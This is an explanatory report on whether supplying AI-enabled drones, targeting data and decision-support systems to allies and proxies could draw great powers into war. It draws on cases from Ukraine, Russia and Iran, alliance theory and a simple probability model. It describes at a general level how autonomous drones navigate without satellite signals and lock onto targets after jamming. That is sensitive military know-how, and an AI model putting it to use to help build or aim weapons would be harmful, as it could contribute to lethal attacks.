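# Escalation risks from AI-enabled military systems supplied to proxies and allied states in crises

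## What are these systems, who supplies them, and what counts as escalation?

States and companies supply allied governments and armed groups with weapons, targeting software and intelligence, and a growing share of these use artificial intelligence (AI). The recipients use them in wars and crises that the supplier does not fully control. A crisis is a confrontation in which leaders think war has become more likely and have limited time to decide. The central question is whether supplying these systems makes a local crisis more likely to become a war between larger powers.

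Most public knowledge of how these systems work comes from the war between Russia and Ukraine, where reporters have watched crews fly them and investigators have taken wreckage apart. This evidence comes from observation rather than experiments, and much of it reaches the public through officials of countries at war and manufacturers that want to sell their products.

In 2025 two Ukrainian soldiers with the call signs Lipa and Bober tried to hit a Russian drone team in warehouses at the edge of Borysivka, an occupied village next to the Russian border. Russian jammers had already stopped two ordinary explosive quadcopters flown by another pilot. Lipa was using a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Bober checked the camera picture against a digital map and agreed on a building. Lipa flipped a switch, and the drone dived on its own. It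 lost its signal on the way down but kept correcting its course and exploded against an outer wall. It was unclear whether it harmed any Russian soldiers, according to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025). Russian specialists later took apart a damaged Bumblebee from the front and reported finding chips and a motherboard "of the highest quality".

The supplier is the state or company that provides a weapon, software, data, service or training, in this case a private American-led venture. The recipient is the allied state or armed group that uses them, here Ukraine. Neither could have called off the attack once the signal was lost, and the adversary ended up with the hardware.

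The Bumblebee is an AI-enabled weapon, meaning that software trained on data does part of the navigation, target recognition, target selection or attack. Suppliers also provide decision-support systems, which combine intelligence, propose targets or rank courses of action for people who then decide.

### What the software on a weapon can do

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses a similar definition and explains that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* points out that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has almost the same wording. Some weapons are both autonomous and AI-enabled, but many AI-enabled drones leave the choice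 of target to a pilot, and some autonomous weapons use no AI at all, as the Turkish news channel Anews notes. For example, a device that fires at anything above a set temperature needs no trained software.

Military writers often classify weapons by the human's role. *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, defines three categories. A system with a human "in the loop" applies force only after a person authorises it. With a human "on the loop", it proceeds by itself while a person supervises and can override it. With the human "out of the loop", it applies force without authorisation or supervision. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) notes that states have not agreed on these as legal categories. A single weapon may not fit one category, because a pilot may fly a drone for most of its journey and software for the last two kilometres, so it is more exact to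 classify each function separately.

Drones normally navigate by satellite, but the Russian and Ukrainian armies both jam those signals. A drone can instead use a camera and photographs of the ground that the crew loads before launch. In flight, software matches the camera's view to the photographs to work out the drone's position and correct its course. Ukrainian military intelligence found a 128-gigabyte drive and a downward-pointing laser sensor in the V2U, a Russian strike drone, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). The drive could hold such photographs, and the laser could support a related method, in which software matches the rise and fall of the terrain against a stored profile. Investigators deduced both uses from the parts.

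To build a system that recognizes objects, developers feed thousands of images to a neural network, a program that derives its own rules from patterns in data, until it can assign a new image to a category such as "military truck" or "person". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warns that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. This matters particularly for supplied weapons, because a recipient may use them in terrain, or against vehicles, that the supplier never trained them for.

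Some drones can also hold a target after the radio link fails, which soldiers call last-mile autonomy. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, sells a module that does this through "pixel lock". The pilot places a cursor over the image of a vehicle and approves the attack, and the software steers the drone at the vehicle, following it if it moves. Early modules worked from 400 metres away; by the summer of 2025 the fifth version worked from 2,000. When a New York Times reporter watched a test, the pilot broke off the dives at the last moment. He could do so because his link still worked, but once a jammer has cut the link, nobody can call off the attack, no matter what drives into the picture.

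Software can lock onto a target without identifying it. On the Molniya, a cheap Russian strike drone, the software tracks a moving object that contrasts with its background but does not classify it, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

A Ukrainian strike from November 2025, or shortly before, is an example from this end of the range. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, Pavlov and Hunder (2025) interviewed a pilot, call sign Mex, who had attacked what appeared to be a Russian tank from 20 kilometres away. A human chose the target and software helped guide the drone to it; without that guidance, Mex told them, "we simply could not hit it." Drones of this type keep flying at the locked image after the pilot loses contact, although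 Pavlov and Hunder do not state that contact failed on this flight. Mex added that the guidance has learned categories such as cars and motorcycles, and that if he places his marker while still two or three kilometres away, it adjusts to the car. The software therefore partly determines the aim even when a person has picked the target.

The V2U is at the other end, with software that chooses the targets. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports a June 2025 statement by Ukraine's Defence Intelligence that the drone's key feature was its ability to "autonomously search for and select targets". United24 Media reported that an operator could still take over at that stage through a Ukrainian mobile-phone SIM card. According to CSIS, wreckage of V2Us from June and July 2025 contained modems, but wreckage from October and November had no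 external communication system. CSIS concludes from this, and from an onboard computer able to run image recognition, that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

The missing modem rules out a remote pilot but does not prove that software picked the target, because a drone flying to stored coordinates needs no modem either. The computer and the recognition network it reportedly runs are stronger evidence that it did than either the missing modem or the drones' reported behaviour. CSIS describes seven V2Us that left their planned route in May 2025 when they detected vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked, and it treats this as a group decision by the machines. But V2Us recovered in the following two months still had modems, so human direction is hard to exclude. CSIS says it is only inferring that the drones keep together by recognising markings on one another's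 wings.

The evidence is better for an attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Russian operators launched a drone towards a particular petrol station, but it hit a wall and three people died. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that the drones used in such attacks carried no antennas. Ukrainian officials could read the code on the unencrypted computer module, which listed the kinds of object to attack, such as propane tanks. People had therefore narrowed the choice to one site, and software chose the aim point within it, which narrowly meets the ICRC's definition. Nvidia, the American chip company, confirmed from photographs that the module was its own, but the account of the code comes from Ukrainian officials.

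Claims about Ukrainian weapons are harder to check. A drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, has described a test in which drones selected and killed targets without human oversight, but Kyiv has not confirmed it, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Ukraine's official position is that a human makes every decision to strike. In Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, says the American-made Hornet drone can pick out a Russian truck or armoured vehicle without a link to its pilot. He also says the precise role of AI in the drone is unclear.

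Last-mile guidance, by contrast, is now routine. In 2024, only about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones that Ukraine acquired were AI-enabled, or half of one per cent. But by the end of 2025 NORDA alone had delivered more than 50,000 modules, and in September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry reported that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January. So for most weapons that a supplier might hand over today, a person still picks the target but cannot change the decision afterwards.

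### Decision-support systems

A decision-support system doesn't carry out the strike itself, which is why it attracts less attention. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a hypothetical case in which analysts ask such a system for targets in an area. The system combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts by civilians nearby. It then produces a ranked list of proposed targets, with a confidence level, the sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it, and the system ranks combinations of aircraft and munitions. When the analyst learns that the target is about to move, they ask for a plan that uses only aircraft already overhead. The revised plan involves a bigger blast,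 and the officers must weigh the risk to civilians against the chance that the target escapes.

Armies already use decision-support systems such as the Pentagon's Maven Smart System. In the imagined case people approve every step, and Directive 3000.09 does not cover decision support. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think this exclusion wrongly presumes that advice leaves human judgement intact. Before the officer sees the list, the system has selected the objects on it, ranked them and estimated the harm. The record would show the same approval whether the officer opened the satellite images, questioned the estimate and asked for alternatives, or accepted the top entry within seconds because the last forty were fine.

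People also tend to trust a machine's output more than they should, which psychologists call automation bias, and time pressure makes checking harder. The Cipher Brief's contributor adds that when a system proposes more targets than anyone can review, approval becomes a formality. None of this makes approval worthless. These are warnings about how people and software can fail together, and they do not measure how officers have used their approvals in war. To judge a particular army, one would want to know how long reviewers spend on each target, what evidence they can see for the recommendation, and how often they refuse it.

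CSET distinguishes predictions that follow from physical laws, such as where a shell will land, from predictions about people, for which good models and data are lacking. A ranked list of military options combines both kinds. In a crisis, the system may predict well whether a missile will reach a radar station but have very little basis for predicting how the government that owns the radar will respond.

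### Five forms of supply

Public evidence is good for weapons and parts, because they leave debris, but limited for other forms of supply. The claims below about visibility and dependence are therefore based partly on reasoning about how each form of supply works.

Finished weapons are the most visible form of supply. Companies sometimes announce the sale, as the German firm Helsing did in February 2025 with 6,000 HX-2 attack drones for Ukraine, on top of an earlier order for 4,000 HF-1s, according to the Financial Times' *Ukraine’s ‘drone war’ hastens development of autonomous weapons*. Even when nobody announces the sale, wreckage can reveal it. A delivered drone can fly without its maker's help, but suppliers of AI-enabled weapons tend to stay involved longer than suppliers of artillery shells, because the software needs updating as the enemy adapts. Over five versions, NORDA increased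 the range of its target lock fivefold. Suppliers can also receive data in return, and Helsing gets some access to non-public battlefield data through its government contracts.

Components and software move with far less notice, and the maker may not know where they end up. CSIS examined 705 AI-relevant components from Russian drones and attributed 57 per cent of the processors and 69 per cent of the memory hardware to American companies. Nvidia does not sell its small computers in Russia, but they arrive through resellers. Russian developers also build on AI models such as Meta's Llama and the Chinese Qwen, whose trained parameters anyone can download. These companies are suppliers only in the loosest sense, because they have no contract with the user and cannot take back a chip or a file.

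Targeting data, such as the coordinates of a command post or a fresh satellite image, leaves no physical evidence on the ground. The other side may suspect from a strike's accuracy that a supplier provided data, but be unable to prove it. A moving vehicle's position may be worthless within the hour, so the recipient needs constant updates and depends heavily on the supplier. Targeting data is also more directly tied to individual strikes than anything else a supplier can send.

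With a remotely hosted service, the supplier keeps the equipment that runs it and the recipient connects to it. The service may be software on the supplier's computers or satellite communication. CSIS calls Starlink, the satellite network of the American company SpaceX, critical for Ukrainian sea drones. Outsiders may find a terminal, but the provider holds the record of its use. The recipient loses the function when the provider ends the service, and so depends on the supplier more than in any other form of supply that involves no personnel. The provider may not always know who is using its service, however. The reconnaissance version of the Russian Molniya drone reportedly uses Starlink too.

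An adversary can capture, kill or film trainers and operators. The recipient needs trainers less as it learns, but a weapon that only the supplier's operators can run remains under the supplier's control. The two roles are hard to separate in practice. At Rubicon, Russia's elite drone centre, the same personnel fight and teach, moving along the front to set up local schools. If a state sent a team like that abroad to "train", it would be hard to show that the team had never flown an attack.

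Suppliers rely on end-use controls, which are technical, contractual or inspection measures, to limit how a recipient uses a system. These controls work better when the recipient keeps depending on the supplier, so they are easier to apply to a hosted service than to a shipment of processors. Attribution means establishing who made the weapon and who launched, ordered or enabled the attack, and it depends partly on what investigators can observe. Each of these questions needs its own evidence, and debris mostly helps identify the maker. If a drone sends no radio signals, investigators have even less evidence about its launch.

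### Allied states and proxies

An allied state can sign a contract about how a weapon will be used and be held responsible for breaking it, and a treaty may oblige the supplier to defend the state. A proxy fights for aims it shares with a supplier that stays out of the fighting. It is typically an armed group, such as the Houthi movement in Yemen, which Iran arms. The supplier has no obligation to defend such a group and can deny the connection, which is part of the appeal of using a proxy. The group also has less to lose than a state does from breaking a promise about where it will fire.

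Some relationships fall between these categories. Ukraine is a state defending its own territory, but no treaty binds the United States to fight for it. Russian officials call it a Western proxy, a label that Kyiv and its supporters reject. The risk of a wider war depends less on the label than on who sets the aims, who could stop the attacks and whom the other side holds responsible.

### What counts as escalation

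Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side considers significant. The definition relies on the sides' perceptions because there is no neutral measure. If one government sees a strike on an airfield as similar to earlier attacks but the other sees it as significantly more serious, the conflict has escalated.

Escalation is deliberate when an actor takes a step intending to raise the stakes. In 1917 Germany returned to unrestricted submarine warfare knowing that this would probably bring in the United States. Inadvertent escalation also begins with a deliberate act, but the actor does not expect the other side to see it as crossing a line. When American-led forces advanced through North Korea towards the Chinese border in 1950, leaders in Washington did not expect the large-scale Chinese intervention that followed. Accidental escalation starts with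 something that nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction or a misidentified target. The drone that missed the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was an accident of this type, and it would have led to accidental escalation if it had killed diplomats from a third country and that country had responded with force.

In *AI and International Security*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Puscas lists all three routes among the ways AI could raise the risk of armed conflict. She looks for confidence-building measures, which are steps short of arms limitation, such as notifications or a hotline, that make one side less likely to misread the other. These measures can do most to prevent accidents and misreadings, but little to stop a government that has decided to escalate.

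Strategists often picture escalation as a ladder. In 1965 the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn drew one with 44 rungs, from a crisis in name only up to all-out nuclear war. The image shows that there are many stopping places between peace and catastrophe, and that each side can choose whether to climb. But it is misleading if it implies that both sides rank actions the same way. They have no agreed rung for a strike in which software picked the target or a foreign company's server did part of the work.

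Supply further complicates what counts as escalation, because several parties can share responsibility for a single attack. A recipient may strike deep inside enemy territory to raise the stakes when the supplier expected it to use the weapon at the front. The recipient has then escalated deliberately, but the supplier didn't want it to, and the enemy has to decide which of them to respond to. If the response draws the supplier into a conflict against its own interest, this is called entrapment.

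## How can supplying a weapon draw the supplier into a war?

Political scientists began studying entrapment long before AI-enabled weapons existed. Their work consists of theory about alliances between states and histories of 1914 and the Cold War. Very little of it deals with AI, so claims about what AI changes are inferences from how the new weapons work. The evidence from current wars is mostly official threats and anonymous briefings.

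### A recipient with its own aims

Economists call the basic difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal gives a task to an agent who has other aims and knows more about the job. For example, a landowner who hires a manager for a distant farm can't watch the manager all day and, after a bad harvest, can't easily tell whether laziness or drought caused it. Contracts, inspections and the threat of dismissal help, but they cost money and still leave the manager some freedom, known as slack.

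A supplier can be drawn into a war by how the recipient uses its weapons. Suppose it provides long-range drones for destroying ammunition depots. The recipient is fighting for survival and would welcome the supplier joining the war, which is what the supplier most wants to avoid. The recipient's officers know the terrain and choose the targets. They attack a radar station that they regard as part of the enemy's air defences, but which also warns the enemy of incoming nuclear missiles. The attack is consistent with their promise to hit only military targets, and the supplier first learns of it from the enemy's foreign ministry.

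Cheap drones make it easier for a government to be drawn into a war as a supplier. The Cipher Brief's *Cheap Drones, Expensive Consequences*, an opinion piece, points out that airpower used to require fighter jets, skilled pilots and a large supply organisation, whereas Iran has passed drones to friendly forces around the Middle East. Most of the saving comes from cheap airframes and commercial electronics, but guidance software further reduces the need for skilled pilots. A government that can send drones without risking its own soldiers may take sides in wars it would otherwise have stayed out of.

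The recipient's continuing need for software updates and fresh coordinates reduces slack, its freedom to act without the supplier's control. The supplier can withhold the coordinates of a radar station, for example, if it doesn't want the station hit. But this dependence also implicates the supplier in whatever the recipient does hit. A government that shipped artillery shells could often say truthfully that it hadn't known where they would land. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) lists slack between patrons and proxies among the firebreaks that kept Cold War crises from spreading, presumably because an adversary could treat a proxy's worst acts as the proxy's own. A supplier that gains more control over the recipient loses some of that protection.

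Speed can also weaken the supplier's control. Its officers may have the right to object to a target, but that right has little effect if the recipient's software finds the target and the drone leaves before the objection arrives.

### Entrapment, abandonment and boldness

*The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) describes two fears that every alliance member has to balance: abandonment, in which an ally fails to help when needed, and entrapment, in which an ally drags it into a war. Reducing one fear tends to increase the other, because a state that proves its loyalty by backing its ally in every quarrel is easier to entrap, while a state that keeps its distance may be left without help. Armenia is a recent example of abandonment. Russia, its traditional protector, was busy in Ukraine when Azerbaijan launched a military operation in 2023, and Armenia then turned towards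 Western security partners.

Support can also change how the ally behaves. Snyder wrote that "the ally may become more intransigent and aggressive if he is supported", just as an opponent may push harder after winning a concession. Insurers call a similar effect moral hazard, where people take more risks when someone else bears part of the loss. A recipient with foreign drones and satellite images may refuse a ceasefire it would otherwise have accepted, or attack targets it would otherwise have left alone.

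Snyder proposed restraining a reckless ally by threatening not to fight for it. A vague commitment makes this threat easier to believe, since the supplier has promised little. But a firm, explicit commitment deters the enemy better. According to Snyder, a state in this position has to restrain its ally without alienating it, while also deterring its opponent without provoking it. In 1914 the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, avoided a clear commitment until it was too late to influence German decisions. Historians still disagree about whether a clear position either way would have prevented the war.

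Weapons don't fit neatly into this scheme, because a supplier that provides drones able to fly without their maker's help gives the recipient the confidence that comes with firm backing but keeps very little of the leverage that comes with vague backing. A hosted service should restrain the recipient more, because the recipient knows the supplier could cut it off at any time. How much more depends on whether the recipient believes the supplier would do so. A supplier that receives valuable battlefield data in return, as Helsing does from Ukraine, has its own reasons to continue the relationship, and the recipient presumably knows this.

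Snyder's theory concerns states that reason as single actors and have formal alliances. An armed group without a treaty can't be entrapped or abandoned in quite the same sense, although it can fear losing its patron. A treaty also doesn't automatically bring a state into its ally's war. Rubin uses Snyder's concept of entrapment to argue that a state may justifiably break its duty to defend an ally if it reasonably expects that ally to entrap it soon and cannot reduce that risk. Among contemporary cases, Kempkey and colleagues worry most about Second Thomas Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea where Chinese vessels have repeatedly confronted Philippine ships. A serious clash there could bring in the United States through its Mutual Defense Treaty with the Philippines.

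### When an ally's defeat would be one's own

A supplier can sometimes see that its ally is behaving recklessly and still have no choice but to follow. *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Jack Snyder, 1990) explains when this happens. It builds on the argument of the international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz that allies of roughly equal strength depend on one another for their security. The paper compares such allies to a chain gang, in which one prisoner who stumbles off a cliff pulls the rest over too. In 1914 Germany could not threaten to sit out Austria-Hungary's war, because its ally's collapse would have left Germany alone in the middle of Europe.

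Equal strength among several powers was not enough to make them commit to their allies, however. The European powers were in a similar position in the 1930s, but each held back, hoping that another would stop Germany. Christensen and Snyder call this buck-passing and explain the difference from 1914 by what leaders believed about war. Before 1914, leaders wrongly thought that attackers had the advantage and an ally might fall quickly, so they committed themselves unconditionally. Before 1939, they wrongly thought that defenders had the advantage and an ally could hold out while others waited.

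AI could bring back the thinking of 1914 if governments came to believe that a first wave of autonomous weapons could destroy an ally's air force and command posts overnight. They would then feel pressure to commit in advance, even if the belief were false. The war in Ukraine has so far given leaders little reason to believe this. Kempkey and colleagues say the war arguably demonstrates technologies that favour the defender, but they warn that later ones may not.

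Most of the relationships discussed here don't meet the conditions for chain-ganging. Christensen and Snyder followed Waltz in arguing that a superpower can survive the defeat of a small, reckless ally, so it has no need to chain itself to that ally and should help only in proportion to what it stands to lose. By this standard, Kempkey and colleagues stretch the term when they apply it to India and Pakistan, since neither the United States nor China would collapse if its partner were defeated. But Christensen and Snyder also concede that Cold War leaders sometimes overcommitted themselves because of domestic politics or mistaken ideas. A supplier of drones to a small ally is therefore unlikely to be forced into the ally's war, but it could still choose to join for similar reasons.

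### A model of the risk

Kempkey and colleagues put these steps together in a simple model. They ask how a conflict that is not between great powers, the handful of states with the greatest military reach, could turn into one that is. Their formula for direct escalation is:

risk of great-power war = conflict rate × great-power involvement rate × escalation rate × (1 − de-escalation rate)

The conflict rate is how often smaller wars occur. The involvement rate is the chance that great powers back opposing sides in such a war. The escalation rate is the chance that this involvement creates real pressure towards a direct clash, and the de-escalation rate is the chance that the powers defuse that pressure.

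For a conflict that has already started, the first factor is 1. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 0.3 chance that great powers back opposing sides, a 0.1 chance that this produces dangerous pressure, and a 0.95 chance that they defuse it. The risk is then 0.3 × 0.1 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.0015, or about one in 670. If they defuse it 90 per cent of the time, the risk doubles to 0.003, or about one in 330.

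The drop in the success rate from 95 to 90 per cent doubles the risk, because the risk is proportional to the failure rate, which rises from 5 to 10 per cent. The involvement factor would have to rise from 0.3 to 0.6 to have the same effect. The better governments already are at defusing crises, the more a small decline matters. A drop of only one percentage point, from 99 to 98 per cent, also doubles the risk. Improving the success rate from 95 to 97.5 per cent would halve the risk, which is a good reason to spend effort on crisis management even if nobody can stop the weapons from spreading.

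Kempkey and colleagues judge only whether each factor is likely to rise or fall as AI improves, without giving it a number. They use the scale of probability terms that British intelligence analysts use. They expect more involvement, because AI-enabled proxies make it cheaper, and more escalation, because autonomous weapons may hit the wrong target and leaders will have less time. They think de-escalation is somewhat likely to get worse, mainly because AI-generated disinformation makes it harder for governments to know what is happening, although better early warning and communication tools could offset or even reverse this.

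The factors also affect one another, so raising one while holding the others fixed would be a mistake. States use proxies partly to avoid fighting each other, and a great power that gets more deeply involved may take more care to hide it. If involvement doubled from 0.3 to 0.6 but the escalation rate fell from 0.1 to 0.05, the total risk would not change.

Kempkey and colleagues use a second formula for indirect effects, in which smaller wars worsen relations between great powers in general. It multiplies both the normal rate of great-power crises and the chance that a crisis ends in war by an instability factor, where 1.0 means that smaller wars make no difference. Supplying weapons could raise this factor even if no single delivery leads to a clash. For example, Russia uses Iranian-designed Shahed drones in Ukraine, and Kempkey and colleagues write that the lessons feed into weapons that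 later reach the Houthis and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran backs.

### What the Cold War record can prove

The United States and the Soviet Union backed opposing sides in dozens of wars over four decades, often with large quantities of modern weapons, and none of these became a direct war between them. This was despite their ideological hostility and, at times, the presence of thousands of advisers close to the fighting. If supplying a proxy were a likely route to a superpower war, one would expect at least one example. Anyone who thinks AI makes this route dangerous has to explain what is different now.

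A record of zero is evidence of low risk, but weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose there were 40 such wars, each with the same independent chance of becoming a superpower war. If that chance were about 7 per cent, the probability of getting through all 40 safely would be 0.93 to the power of 40, or roughly 5 per cent. Statisticians could therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the risk per war was no more than about 7 per cent, but they couldn't rule out any lower figure. At 2 per cent per war, a clean record would happen 45 per cent of the time, and the next 40 wars would more likely than not include a catastrophe. Because 7 per cent is only an upper limit, the true risk may also have been one in a million.

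The record also can't show how good the superpowers were at de-escalation. In wars where both are already involved, with the escalation rate of 0.1 from the invented example, superpowers that defuse 95 per cent of dangerous situations have an 82 per cent chance of getting through 40 wars without a failure to defuse one. Defusing only 90 per cent doubles the risk in each war, but still leaves a 67 per cent chance of getting through all 40. A historian looking at a clean record could therefore hardly tell which rate was the true one.

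The wars were not independent cases either. The same two governments managed nearly all of them, under the same threat of nuclear retaliation, and learned from earlier scares. If the 40 wars contained only as much information as 10 independent ones, the upper limit on the risk would rise from 7 to about 26 per cent. The record is therefore weaker evidence that the risk was low, but it doesn't show that the risk was high. Learning also suggests that the later wars were safer than the early ones, but this is reassuring only while governments remember the lessons.

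Chinese and American armies fought each other in Korea for more than two years, so the count is zero only if China was not yet a great power or if one counts only wars between the superpowers. Counting Korea as one case in 40, the upper limit would be about 11 per cent. Soviet pilots also secretly fought American pilots over Korea. The US government knew but kept quiet because publicity would have brought pressure to retaliate.

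Those pilots illustrate the second half of the objection, that deniability can restrain escalation. A government that can pretend not to know who attacked it can choose not to respond. Kempkey and colleagues give the example of the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, where Russia worked through local proxies from 2014 and kept the conflict below the level of a confrontation with NATO. The sharp escalation came in February 2022, when Russia stopped relying on proxies and invaded openly. The Donbas is a good example of restraint between great powers, but it is less reassuring for people in the region, since eight years of proxy war did not prevent the larger war.

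Kempkey and colleagues reply that the superpowers avoided war because they repeatedly managed dangerous situations successfully, sometimes only just. The 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours led the United States to raise its forces' alert level to DEFCON 3. American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. In 41 per cent of 58 cases in which a great power had committed itself to defending an ally, the adversary escalated anyway. When the Air Force rushed missiles onto alert at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, a single crew could physically have launched them without authorisation.

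This shows that nuclear deterrence was more fragile than it looked, but only the 1973 alert grew directly out of a war between the superpowers' clients. The false alarms would have occurred without any proxy wars, and the 58 cases concern promises of defence, which most proxies never received. So there is fairly good evidence that the Cold War was constantly dangerous, but weaker evidence that supplying proxies caused much of the danger.

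Kempkey and colleagues argue that four things kept the peace: direct communication between the two capitals, hours in which to decide, loose ties between patrons and proxies, and a shared understanding of nuclear red lines. They worry that AI weakens several of these at once. They write in one place that autonomous systems erode deniability, and in another that AI makes involvement more deniable. Both can be true of different forms of supply. A Western processor in a drone does not commit anyone to the war, whereas a daily feed of coordinates makes the supplier part of each attack, even if the public never sees the proof.

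They think AI is "somewhat likely" to increase the chance of great-power war through proxy conflicts, but that the increase may be small. They are more confident about its direction than its size, and their conclusion holds only if capable AI reaches smaller states and armed groups.

### Russia's threats against Ukraine's suppliers

Russia's nuclear doctrine treats aggression against Russia by a non-nuclear state "with the participation or support of a nuclear state" as "their joint attack". Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, but its supporters the United States, Britain and France do. The clause is in paragraph 11 of *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), the Russian Foreign Ministry's official English text of the doctrine, which President Vladimir Putin approved on 19 November 2024. According to the Belfer Center at Harvard University, Putin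 had proposed the clause two months earlier to dissuade the West from helping Ukraine militarily.

The clause defines who counts as an attacker, while a separate part of the doctrine sets out the conditions for using nuclear weapons. One condition is conventional aggression that creates a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* notes that the 2020 version set a higher bar, a threat to "the very existence of the state". Two other conditions are particularly relevant to supplied drones. One is an attack on infrastructure that would disrupt the response of Russia's nuclear forces, which could include a recipient's strike on a missile-warning radar. The other is reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross the Russian border. The doctrine does not say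 how many drones are "massive", and it lists the adversary's uncertainty about Russia's response as a principle of deterrence.

Since then Ukraine has repeatedly sent large numbers of drones across the border, its nuclear-armed supporters have continued to help it, and Russia has not used nuclear weapons. Russia's threshold for using them is therefore higher than the broadest reading of the text implies, but nobody outside the Kremlin knows how much higher.

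In 2026 the threats moved from states to companies. GZH's *Rússia diz que fábricas de drone da Europa podem ser alvos legítimos* (2026) reports that on 15 April, after European governments had decided to expand drone production for Ukraine, Russia's defence ministry published a list of 21 firms in ten European countries, Israel and Turkey that make drones or their components. The ministry said that Europe was turning into Ukraine's "strategic rear". Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, said that it should be read as a list of potential targets, and that when the strikes would come depended on what happened next. Not every firm on the list makes weapons. Ynetnews' *Russia threatens to strike Israel-based drone production firm* identifies one as Elsight, an Israeli company that Moscow accuses of supplying the modules that connect drones to mobile-phone networks.

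Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, repeated on 30 September that European plants arming Ukraine were potential military targets, according to ПРАЙМ's *МИД назвал заводы по производству оружия для ВСУ в Европе военными целями* (2026). In November she said that civilian staff of foreign defence companies who take a direct part in attacks on Russia are also lawful targets and should face prosecution, according to Vedomosti's *Захарова назвала сотрудников зарубежных оборонных заводов законными целями* (2026). A week earlier she had said that Russia's military planning took account of Destinus, a European drone maker that Moscow accuses of providing the weapon for an attack on the Crimean Bridge, according to 72news.ru's *МИД назвал законными целями участвующих в атаках сотрудников западного ВПК* (2026). But in the same month she said that Russia had no intention of attacking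 NATO members, according to El Balad's *موسكو*.

In the model's terms, Russia is trying to reduce involvement by making escalation look more likely. Such threats can work because of what Snyder calls the fear of entrapment: voters near a factory in Munich or Riga may ask whether supplying Ukraine is worth the danger. The threats are also risky for Moscow. If European companies keep producing, it must either carry out an attack that could start a war with NATO or accept that its next warning will be less credible. Russia's choice of threats over strikes supports the view that suppliers can do a great deal without being drawn into the war, but it doesn't show that there is no limit.

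AI plays little part in Moscow's stated complaint, which is about the number of drones and where companies build them. Unlike a company that makes shells, a drone maker has engineers who update the weapon's software after each battle. AI could become more important if Russia treated those engineers as direct participants in the attacks.

### Reported Russian help for Iran

The other recent case comes from the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began at the end of February 2026. A week later, two anonymous officials told the Associated Press that Russia had given Iran information that could help it strike American warships and aircraft. They cautioned that US intelligence had not found Russia directing how Iran used it (Los Angeles Times, *Russia has provided Iran with information*, 2026). *Russia is aiding Iran's war effort* (Bertrand, Sciutto and colleagues, 2026) also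 relied on unnamed sources, who said much of the information was satellite imagery. An Iranian drone had killed six American service members in Kuwait a few days earlier, but it was unclear whether Russian data had contributed to that attack or any other.

Later reports went further. Newsmax's *US Officials Warn Russia-Iran Cooperation Expanding in Middle East* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report, citing people familiar with the matter, that Russia had sent Iran images for planning strikes and assessing the damage, along with components that improved the navigation and accuracy of its Shahed drones. Nicole Grajewski, an analyst quoted in the article, saw a shift in Iran's strikes towards radars and command posts, which resembled Russian practice in Ukraine. The shift is consistent with Russian help but doesn't prove it, since Iran could have learned the same lesson by watching the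 war. In April, Ukrainian intelligence counted at least 24 Russian satellite surveys across 11 countries for Iran's benefit, according to Ynetnews' *Russian satellites helped Iran target US and regional sites* (2026). However, Ukraine has an interest in persuading Washington that Russia is helping to attack American troops.

Officials said much less on the record. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that any such help was "clearly" making no difference to the war. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called Russia and China "not really a factor". President Donald Trump said Russia might be helping Iran "a bit". The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, at first said that Iran had not asked for military assistance and would not say whether Russia had provided any. The Kremlin later denied the allegations. No government directly involved publicly confirmed that Russian data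 had guided an attack, and none of these reports says that the images or the drone upgrades used AI. The case can therefore help test the effects of supplying targeting data, but not the added effect of AI.

If the anonymous accounts are correct, Russia helped Iran locate American soldiers during a war in which some of them died, and the United States chose to play it down. This is close to what happened over Korea. Washington had good reasons not to want a confrontation with Moscow, and the lack of a proven link between Russia's help and any particular attack made it easier to avoid one. If the United States had adopted a rule like Russia's paragraph 11, it could have called Iran's strikes a joint attack, because Iran has no nuclear weapons and Russia does. Russia could object that Iran was only responding to an attack, but Ukraine can say the same.

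The United States may also have held back because Russia's help was not very effective. Olivia Wales, a White House spokeswoman, said that Iran's missile attacks had fallen by 90 per cent and its drone attacks by 95 per cent. If better software had helped Iran use the same images to hit an aircraft carrier with thousands of sailors aboard, the White House would have found it much harder to say that Russia's help made no difference.

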